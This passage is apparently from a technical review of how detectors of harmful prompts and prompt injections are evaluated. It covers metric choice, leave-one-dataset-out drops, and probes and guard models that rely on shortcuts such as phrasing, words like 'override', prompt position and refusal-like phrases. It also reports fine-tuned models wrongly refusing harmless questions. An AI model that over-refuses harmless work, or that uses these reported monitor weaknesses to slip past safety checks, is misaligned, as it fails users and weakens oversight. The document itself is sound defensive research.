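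The same concern applies to Fomin's pool, because examples from its 11 single-class datasets can form positive-negative pairs only with examples from other sources. The pooled leave-one-dataset-out AUROC also compares scores from separately trained probes, one for each held-out dataset, and a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing for each probe.

Pooling can also make a detector look worse. Suppose harmful prompts score 0.9 in one source and 0.5 in another, while harmless prompts score 0.6 and 0.1. The ranking is perfect within each source, but the detector needs a different threshold for each. Harmful prompts from the second source score below harmless prompts from the first, so if all four groups are the same size, the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

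Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, devised three measures that separate these cases. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, and wanted to know whether toxicity classifiers treated comments about some identity groups unfairly. Each measure is an ordinary AUROC on part of the data, where "background" means all comments outside the group:

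- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments within the group. A low value means that the classifier can't rank the group's comments.
- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic background comments with harmless comments from the group. A low value means that the group is likely to suffer false alarms.
- **BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless background comments with toxic comments from the group. A low value means that the classifier is likely to miss toxic comments in the group.

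The team applied them to two versions of the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a public moderation service. The test set had 77,000 simple sentences built from templates with 50 identity terms, half of them toxic. These are the results for sentences containing the word "homosexual":

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 |

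The first version ranked these sentences almost perfectly among themselves. But it scored them so high that when Borkan and colleagues paired a harmless one with a toxic sentence about another group, the harmless one usually scored higher. A threshold that suited the other sentences would have wrongly flagged many of these harmless ones. The developers reduced the problem in the later version by adding harmless training examples that contained such words. On real comments, the measures were lower and varied more between groups, so the template sentences probably understate the problem.

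The separate measures replaced pinned AUC, which gave a single figure per group. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues explain that pinned AUC can overstate or understate bias when some groups have a larger share of toxic comments than others.

None of the three AUCs reliably detects a small shift in scores. In one simulation, a group's comments scored higher than the background's, but harmless comments hardly ever scored above toxic ones, and all three AUCs were at least 0.99. The team therefore added the average equality gap, which compares the group's scores with the background's among comments with the same label. For toxic comments, it is ½ minus the probability that a random background comment scores above a random one from the group. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means no consistent difference. In that simulation, it was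 0.42. A shift like this doesn't harm the ranking, but it can move scores across an existing threshold.

The same approach works for prompt datasets if each source counts as a group. It also gives single-class datasets a usable AUROC, because a developer can compare HarmBench's harmful prompts, or Dolly's harmless ones, with prompts of the opposite class from other sources. The AUROC then depends on the comparison set, since a difference in style alone can raise it.

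### Is precision-recall area better when harm is rare?

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold changes. Many researchers consider the area under this curve (often called AUPRC or average precision) a better measure than AUROC when one class is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUROC potentially "deceptive" in such cases, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) makes a similar claim, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier.

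When there are many harmless prompts, a large number of false alarms can still be a small false-alarm rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated a classifier with an AUROC of 0.8 and set the threshold to catch 500 of 1,000 positives. It raised 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000 negatives. Precision dropped from about 75% to about 25%, but the ROC curve stayed the same. Similarly, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, reports an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of 0.32 for a simulated rare class.

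Saito and Rehmsmeier also compared two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8. The one that placed more positives at the very top of its ranking scored higher only on precision-recall area. They then tested programs that search for a type of gene on real data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but the highest precision-recall area, 0.106. Random scores would give a precision-recall area of about 0.008.

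McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason to prefer one measure. They write both in terms of t, the score of a randomly chosen harmful prompt:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / P(s(x) > t)]

FPR(t) is the false-alarm rate with the threshold at t, and P(s(x) > t) is the share of all prompts that score above t. Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the formula for AUPRC differs from the one for AUROC only in dividing FPR(t) by that share. The share is small when t is high, so AUPRC gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

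Case B has an AUROC of 0.44 and an average precision of 0.625. Swapping the harmless prompt at 0.4 with the harmful one just below it, at 0.3, raises AUROC to 0.50 and average precision to 0.667. Swapping the bottom two prompts also raises AUROC to 0.50, but raises average precision to only 0.643. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any wrongly ordered neighbouring pair improves AUROC by the same amount, but improves AUPRC more when the pair has higher scores.

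They conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUROC when the harm from each kind of error is unknown or when misses are especially harmful, because catching the last few positives means correcting mistakes at low scores. AUPRC suits tasks in which false positives are much worse than misses, such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

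They also found that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC helped the first group much more, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking of the second group worse, whereas choosing by AUROC improved both. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker, with mixed results where the groups had similar prevalence, and the supporting theorem assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for one group. Still, a developer who selects detectors by AUPRC should check how they perform on languages or topics in which harmful prompts are rare.

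McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced classes. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Richardson and colleagues trace the claim to a brief remark by Davis and Goadrich, who offered an intuition but didn't test it.

The rebuttals make a convincing case for using AUROC to compare models, but AUROC does not show how many flags will be correct. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that AUROC favours neither class but does not reflect absolute numbers of errors. AUROC also does not distinguish a detector that is strong at low false-alarm rates from one that is strong at higher ones. To make that distinction, Richardson and colleagues recommend measuring only the relevant part of the ROC curve.

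AUROC has a clear advantage over AUPRC for studying distribution shift, because AUPRC changes with prevalence, which differs between datasets. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC, dividing AUPRC by the baseline, and rescaling it between the baseline and 1. None of these removed the effect of prevalence, because the size of the effect depends on the classifier. So there is no simple way to correct Llama Guard's lower AUPRC on ToxicChat for prevalence.

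An operator who needs precision can calculate it for any point on the ROC curve and any expected prevalence:

precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR]

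## How far do scores fall when a whole data source is held out?

The most detailed evidence comes from Fomin, who ran both an in-distribution test and a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test of activation probes on the same pool of prompts. Probes on four language models had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 when the test prompts came from datasets used in training, but only 0.829 to 0.920 when they came from datasets left out of training. The experiment does not explain why the scores fell.

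### The experiment

The pool has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, most of which contribute at most 10,000 prompts each. Of the prompts, 47% are harmful. These include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information such as a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email or other material that a chatbot processes for its user.

Fomin ran each prompt through a language model and recorded the activations at the last token of the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B, the main model, the activations were 4,096 numbers from the final layer. The probe was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

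The in-distribution test was five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. For LODO, Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets that used identical instructions. This left 17 datasets to hold out, so each language model had 17 separately trained probes.

| Language model | Cross-validated AUROC | LODO AUROC | Drop (points) |
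|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The drop in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 means that, ignoring ties, the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. The LODO figures may be slightly too high, because Fomin chose which layer to read by its LODO accuracy for every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

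A larger language model did not prevent the drop. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B reached 83.0% accuracy under LODO, compared with 81.8% for the 8B model. A fine-tuned text classifier also lost accuracy in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026). It scored 100% on a random split, where training and test prompts shared templates, but 75.5% on a split that withheld three types of attack from training.

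### Why some datasets suffer more than others

Six of the datasets have official test splits, which allow a direct comparison. The "familiar" column below gives a probe's accuracy when its training data included other prompts from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Harmful | Familiar | Held out | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, with harmless prompts | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
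| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, with harmless prompts | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Instruction overrides and politically biased prompts, with harmless prompts | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Attempts to manipulate context, with harmless prompts | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

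The two accuracy figures for each dataset come from different samples, so small differences between them mean little. Deepset's test split has only 116 prompts, so its accuracy has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The large drops are much bigger than chance would explain. On Mosscap, the probe went from missing one attack in 200 to missing one in five, and on Enron it went from flagging fewer than 1% of harmless emails to flagging 17.4%.

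The differences arise partly because some held-out datasets are similar to datasets still in the training data. Fomin checked this by holding out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench was 71.1% when they were held out one at a time, but 44.6% when both were held out together. Their prompts produce similar activations in the model, so training on one had helped the probe classify the other.

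Training on related datasets can also mislead the probe. LLMail consists of emails with planted instructions, and accuracy on it rose by 9.9 points when Fomin removed the other two prompt-injection datasets from training along with it. A similar effect may explain the false alarms on Enron. Without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data come from LLMail and BIPIA, where nearly all the examples are attacks, so a probe could easily learn to treat the email format as a sign of an attack. Fomin did not test this explanation directly.

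The type of attack does not reliably predict how far scores fall. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. The results also depend heavily on the language model. InjecAgent contains instructions planted in the output of software tools. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of them without having trained on any, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

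Detection rates depend even on which token's activations the probe reads. When Fomin read Llama's activations four tokens later, the rate fell from 71% to 29% on LLMail but rose from 43% to 65% on HarmBench. A LODO result therefore applies to a particular combination of dataset, language model and probe, and doesn't show that the dataset is hard in general.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026) also report uneven results in *Gate AI*, a commercial evaluation that uses LODO as a routine check on a detector tested on 16 public benchmarks. The detector's F1 score was between 98.4% and 98.7% in every fold of ordinary cross-validation. Under LODO, its score on one benchmark fell well below the average, which they attribute to that benchmark's role-playing structure.

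### What the summary figures leave out

Each of Fomin's accuracy figures for the 11 single-class datasets reflects only one kind of error. On the six all-harmful datasets, the detection rate ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 98.9% on InjecAgent. On the five all-harmless datasets, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17.4% on Enron.

Only the six mixed datasets test for both kinds of error at once, and even there accuracy needs a baseline:

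| Mixed dataset | Harmful | Probe's LODO accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 95.3% | 63.1% | 95.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.5% | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| Jayavibhav | 49.7% | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Qualifire | 40.0% | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Deepset | 37.2% | 77.7% | 62.8% |
| SafeGuard | 30.3% | 96.7% | 69.7% |

On BIPIA and WildJailbreak, flagging every prompt would have been more accurate than using the probe. The probe was less accurate on Jayavibhav than on WildJailbreak, but it beat the baseline on Jayavibhav by almost 19 points.

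The pooled AUROC of 0.912 barely reflects the failure on HarmBench, because HarmBench supplies only 400 of about 49,000 harmful prompts and so has a weight of 0.8%. If its prompts went from outscoring every harmless prompt to outscoring none, pooled AUROC would fall by only 0.008. The detection rate of 43% was measured at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

The choice of metric also affects comparisons between probes. A small neural network trained on the same Llama activations had a LODO accuracy of 80.1%, less than two points below the logistic regression, but its pooled AUROC was seven points lower, at 0.841. On HarmBench it caught slightly more than the logistic regression did, at 44.8%.

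Scores also fall on test sets that contain both classes, so single-class test sets don't account for the whole drop. Fomin looked at the mixed datasets separately, leaving out BIPIA because it is nearly all harmful. The gap between cross-validation and LODO averaged 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. But the probes had still trained on many single-class datasets, and the comparison can't show how they would have done without them.

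LODO also had some overlap between training and test data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the examples had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them harmless, including common instructions and email headers. A probe could therefore be trained on some of the "held-out" harmless prompts, which would make its false-alarm rate look too low. Removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap.

### Do the probes recognise datasets instead of harm?

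Fomin proposes that probes partly rely on clues to a prompt's source, which help in cross-validation but are useless on a dataset the probe was not trained on. Some of these clues can come from the prompt's wording, but Fomin looked for them in the activations.

The first piece of evidence is that a prompt's source can be predicted from activations. Fomin trained a logistic regression to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number, or feature, is meant to represent one recognisable concept. With the raw activations that the main probe used, accuracy was 89.1%.

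That shows only that the clues are available. To see whether the harm probe used them, Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that best distinguished the datasets. If w is the harm probe's list of weights and Pw is the part of w that lies along those directions, the overlap is:

overlap = ‖Pw‖² / ‖w‖²

For 16 random directions out of 4,096, the expected overlap is 16/4,096, or 0.4%. The measured overlap was 9.2%.

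Removing the 16 directions from the activations lowered LODO accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random ones made almost no difference. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that information about the dataset and about harm partly share the same directions, so removing one damages the other.

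The overlap could have a less worrying explanation. A classifier can tell AdvBench, which is all harmful, from Dolly, which is all harmless, by recognising harmful requests, so some of the "dataset" directions may be harm directions. The overlap would then come partly from how the labels are divided among the datasets, and that part would not be evidence that the harm probe relies on the wrong clues.

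Fomin also looked for individual features whose usefulness depends on one dataset. The measure, coefficient retention, compares a feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after each dataset is left out:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight in a probe trained without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 0.1 in the probe trained without Mosscap, and at least 1.8 in each of the others. Its retention is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05. A negative retention means that the feature switched from counting towards harm to counting against it, or the reverse.

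Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, so checking only which prompts activate each feature would have missed these six.

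But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will also lose its weight when the dataset is held out. Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction prompts, accounts for six of the shortcuts.

The most direct test was to delete the 14 shortcut features, which should have raised LODO scores if those features had caused the drop. Average AUROC on the mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866, with a gain of 2.8 points on Deepset and a loss of 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Other features apparently carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

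### Seven remedies that did not work

Fomin tried seven existing methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their training data, using Gemma-3-27B for the last one below and Llama-3.1-8B for the other six.

| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise the probe if a second classifier can identify the dataset (domain-adversarial training) | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
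| Give each dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same reweighting | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Delete the shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of the methods brings performance close to its cross-validated level. The adversarial method's results varied widely between runs, and Fomin says the search for good settings was not exhaustive.

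These failures are weak evidence for the overlap explanation, because such methods often fail elsewhere. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, carefully run, did as well as the best of them. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result for text. In its toxicity tests, classifiers were trained on public comments and tested on three other datasets. The best of five methods raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.6% on one dataset but lowered it slightly on the other two.

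### Do familiar-data scores still rank detectors correctly?

A large drop would matter less to someone choosing a detector if every candidate dropped in a predictable way. The best on familiar data would still be the best elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found just such a pattern in image recognition, using more than 3,000 trained models. When they plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data, the points usually fell close to a straight line:

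Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 58% to 59%. If a is 1 and b is −1, for example, a model with 97.7% accuracy on familiar data gets 84.1% on new data, and a model with 84.1% gets 50%. Both models lose a lot of accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. On several image datasets, accuracy on familiar data explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy on new data, measured on the transformed scale.

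Miller and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model. In the model, two classes form round clouds of points, and the shift changes the clouds' size and separation and moves their centres in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction rarely lines up with anything a classifier relies on, so all classifiers are affected in much the same way. The linear trend can break down if the shift is in a direction the classifiers rely on. This is a serious limitation for harmful-content detection, because a new dataset may lack the very features that worked in training.

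Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. On tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new hospital. Using the same slides, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that as training continued, accuracy often rose slightly on the familiar hospitals and fell on the new one. They found similar reversals in four of five other datasets, and argue that earlier researchers missed them by comparing too narrow a range of models.

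Yuan and colleagues tested toxic-text classifiers that varied in size and amount of training. Models that did better on familiar comments usually did better elsewhere too. The exception was a set of comments that an automated process had altered to fool classifiers, where the models that did best on familiar comments did worst. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these models relied more on spurious clues, which the alterations had removed.

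An overall positive trend can also hide a negative one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 710 models to detect toxic comments, then searched the unfamiliar test data for a subset where the trend reversed and found one containing 25,000 of the 52,823 comments. A reversal in the models used for the search would prove little, but they also checked the result on separate models. Random subsets kept the positive trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the trend.

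Fomin's four language models allow a small test of the claim. Gemma-3-27B had the highest AUROC in both cross-validation and LODO, which fits the claim. But Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest cross-validated AUROC and came second under LODO, well ahead of both Qwen models. Of the five pairs of models with different cross-validated scores, three kept the same order under LODO and two reversed.

Four models are far too few to refute a trend that Miller and colleagues measured across thousands of models, and their trend concerned accuracy, not AUROC. The more practical problem is that the cross-validated scores span only 0.003, compared with 0.091 under LODO, so they are of very little help in judging which model is better. The ranking under LODO also depends on the metric. Gemma had the highest AUROC, but its probes reached at most 76.2% accuracy at the fixed threshold, compared with 81.8% for Llama.

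A developer who found Gemma too large to run and chose among the other three models by cross-validated AUROC would have picked one of the Qwen models. Either one has a LODO AUROC at least 0.067 lower than Llama's.

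## What do classifiers learn in place of harmfulness?

A detector can score well on familiar data without recognising harm if some other feature separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Fomin's results suggest that detectors rely partly on clues about a prompt's source, but the results identify few of those clues. Other researchers have found specific clues by editing prompts and checking how the detector's decisions change.

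### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more challenging conditions. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions of the shapes instead of their appearance, so it easily classified new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the positions changed.

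A classifier can learn any feature that separates the classes in its training data, and it will also score well on a random held-out split where the same feature separates them. Suppose half the prompts in a pool are harmful, and 98% of the harmful ones but 2% of the harmless ones begin with "How do I". A detector that flags every prompt beginning with those words is 98% accurate on the training data and about 98% accurate on a random held-out part. On a new source where 40% of both classes begin that way, it catches 40% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 40% of harmless ones, which is no better than chance.

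A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help, because it often contains the same regularities. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so identifying the hospital was enough to make fairly good predictions. Harmful-content detectors trained on single-class datasets can use an even better shortcut, since the source alone gives the label.

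### Probes that miss most of HarmBench

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained activation probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the gap between two classes, and used the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. The harmless training prompts were everyday instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful ones were questions from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

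On held-out prompts from the same two sources, the probes were 98.8% to 100% accurate. On unseen datasets, they caught 0% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of AdvBench, and wrongly flagged 4.8% to 20.8% of Dolly. Larger language models didn't solve the problem. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful source, the probe caught 29% of HarmBench on Llama-3.1-8B and 13% on Llama-3.1-70B.

Wang and colleagues also tested probes on the first and middle layers of three models, and these still detected less than half of AdvBench. Safety training made little difference. Probes on models without it did slightly better in two of three comparisons.

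The probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained with ForbiddenQuestions shows what such results would mean in use. It was 99.4% accurate on familiar data, let through 94.2% of Dolly and caught 7.5% of HarmBench. Suppose it runs on 20,000 prompts, of which 5% resemble HarmBench and the rest resemble Dolly:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,102 | 17,898 | 19,000 |

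The probe's accuracy is 89.9%, lower than the 95% it would score by flagging nothing. Macro F1 and balanced accuracy are both 0.51. The probe flags 5.8% of harmless prompts, and flagging 5.8% of all prompts at random would catch almost as many harmful ones. Only 6.4% of the probe's flags are correct.

We can't tell from these figures whether the probe's ranking failed too, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a single threshold, which limits AUROC only loosely. The probe classified both prompts correctly in 0.075 × 0.942, or 7%, of harmful-harmless pairs, so it must have ranked those pairs correctly. It got both wrong in 0.925 × 0.058, or 5%, and must have ranked those incorrectly. The remaining pairs could be in either order, so AUROC could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.95.

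### Sentence form and alarming words

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with naive Bayes classifiers that only counted words and short word sequences. On familiar data, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and most scored above 95%. Counting words is therefore enough to do well on familiar data, though the probes don't necessarily rely on the same words.

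In the next experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and ordinary instructions, then tested them on the edited prompts. Accuracy was between 8% and 37%, so the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts.

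GPT-4o then paraphrased the edited prompts, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the sentence form. Accuracy on the AdvBench and HarmBench versions rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to "instructional patterns", meaning the way harmful requests are typically phrased.

The edited prompts are good evidence that the form of a sentence can trigger a false alarm. The paraphrases are weaker evidence, because all of them are harmless and a probe that flags nothing would score 100%. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts too, and checking whether the probes still caught them, would make the test stronger.

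Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on the harmless part of XSTest, a set of prompts with alarming words in innocent contexts, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. But a question like that is phrased like a harmful request and also contains an alarming word, so the result can't separate the two causes.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of single words. The researchers tested both separate filters and language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. They inserted a word common in attacks, such as "override", into one copy of a harmless prompt and a technical term of similar length into another. The attack-related word raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while the technical term did not.

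In the same study, a question's position in the prompt also affected whether the model refused it. Given two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original model refused 0.5% and 4%, respectively. In the fine-tuning data, attacks usually came late in the prompt.

When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the language models themselves whether prompts were harmful, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the probes, which they say fail to use the models' information about harmfulness. Alternatively, a model may represent harm more clearly when someone asks about it.

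*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) provides some support for that explanation. David and Fomin added a short instruction after each prompt telling the model to classify it as malicious or benign, then trained probes on the activations at the end of the instruction. AUROC on held-out HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.85 to 0.92 on Gemma-4-12B and from 0.89 to 0.93 on Qwen3.5-9B. Asking for a choice between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, so the gain didn't depend on alarming words in the instruction. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

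### Do broadly trained detectors have the same problem?

Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each source and paired one harmful source with one harmless source. Any consistent difference between Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions would therefore have separated the classes. A probe trained on many sources has fewer such shortcuts, and Fomin's results for the same language model are much better:

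| Training data for the Llama-3.1-8B probe | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca (Wang and colleagues) | 7.5% | 15.2% | 94.2% |
| BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca (Wang and colleagues) | 29.0% | 41.7% | 86.0% |
| All datasets except the one tested (Fomin) | 42.8% | 90.8% | 99.6% |

Some of this improvement comes from training on datasets similar to the test set rather than from variety. When Fomin held out HarmBench and AdvBench together, the probe's accuracy on them was 44.6%, not far above the BeaverTailsEval probe's results. Broad training reduced false alarms on Dolly more convincingly, although the training data still included other sets of everyday instructions.

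*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) combined separate probes for many kinds of harm and tested them on 100 HarmBench prompts. The combination did well at the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B but missed more prompts at the first and last layers, and it did much worse overall on Qwen2-7B. Variety in the training data seems to help, but not reliably.

A classifier can learn a shortcut even from a large training set. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) collected about 23,000 simulated agent runs for each of six language models. In the usual training data for such probes, the harmless examples are other moments from attacked runs, so they differ from the attacks in position and length. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length, with no text or activations, had an AUROC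 of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run without the injected text. In applications seen during training, the standard probes' median AUROC was 0.99 on the usual test but 0.87 against the twins, so the probes had learned something about the attacks themselves. But at the default threshold, they flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of harmless messages formatted like attacks.

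Adding such harmless examples to the training data, along with attacks in plain text, cut those false-alarm rates to 17% and 11%. The original training labels had barely penalized the probes for relying on position and formatting. But in applications they had not been trained on, the new probes caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

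Kramár and colleagues took a similar approach for Gemini. Their training data includes harmless questions about past security breaches, and conversations that seem to be building up to an attack but never become harmful.

Guard models appear to rely much less on alarming words than Wang and colleagues' probes do. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents a detector trained on the moderation dataset WildGuardMix that flags only 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The detector differs from the probes in both method and training data, so we can't tell which made the difference.

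The weakness still exists. *Safety Reconstructed* tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. The Granite model's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5%. Guard models can also learn shortcuts for judging chatbots' answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that some, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, can mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one if it contains a phrase typical of refusals.

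The near-total failures that Wang and colleagues found are therefore a poor estimate of how often broadly trained detectors fail. Wang and colleagues' explanation also applies to larger detectors trained on more data, which react to words, position and formatting too.

### Testing for shortcuts with HateCheck

An overall score on a held-out dataset rarely shows which shortcut a detector has learned. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 29 "functional tests" for hate-speech detectors, each covering one kind of expression. Eighteen contain hateful statements, and 11 harmless statements that resemble them. The team chose the tests by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Five annotators checked every example, which left 3,728 with clear labels.

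Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives each detector's accuracy on seven of the tests:

| Test | Correct label | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate containing swear words | Hateful | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
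| Swearing without hate | Harmless | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Hate containing a slur | Hateful | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Harmless | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Hate phrased as a negated positive statement | Hateful | 85.0% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no one in a group deserves to die | Harmless | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
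| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

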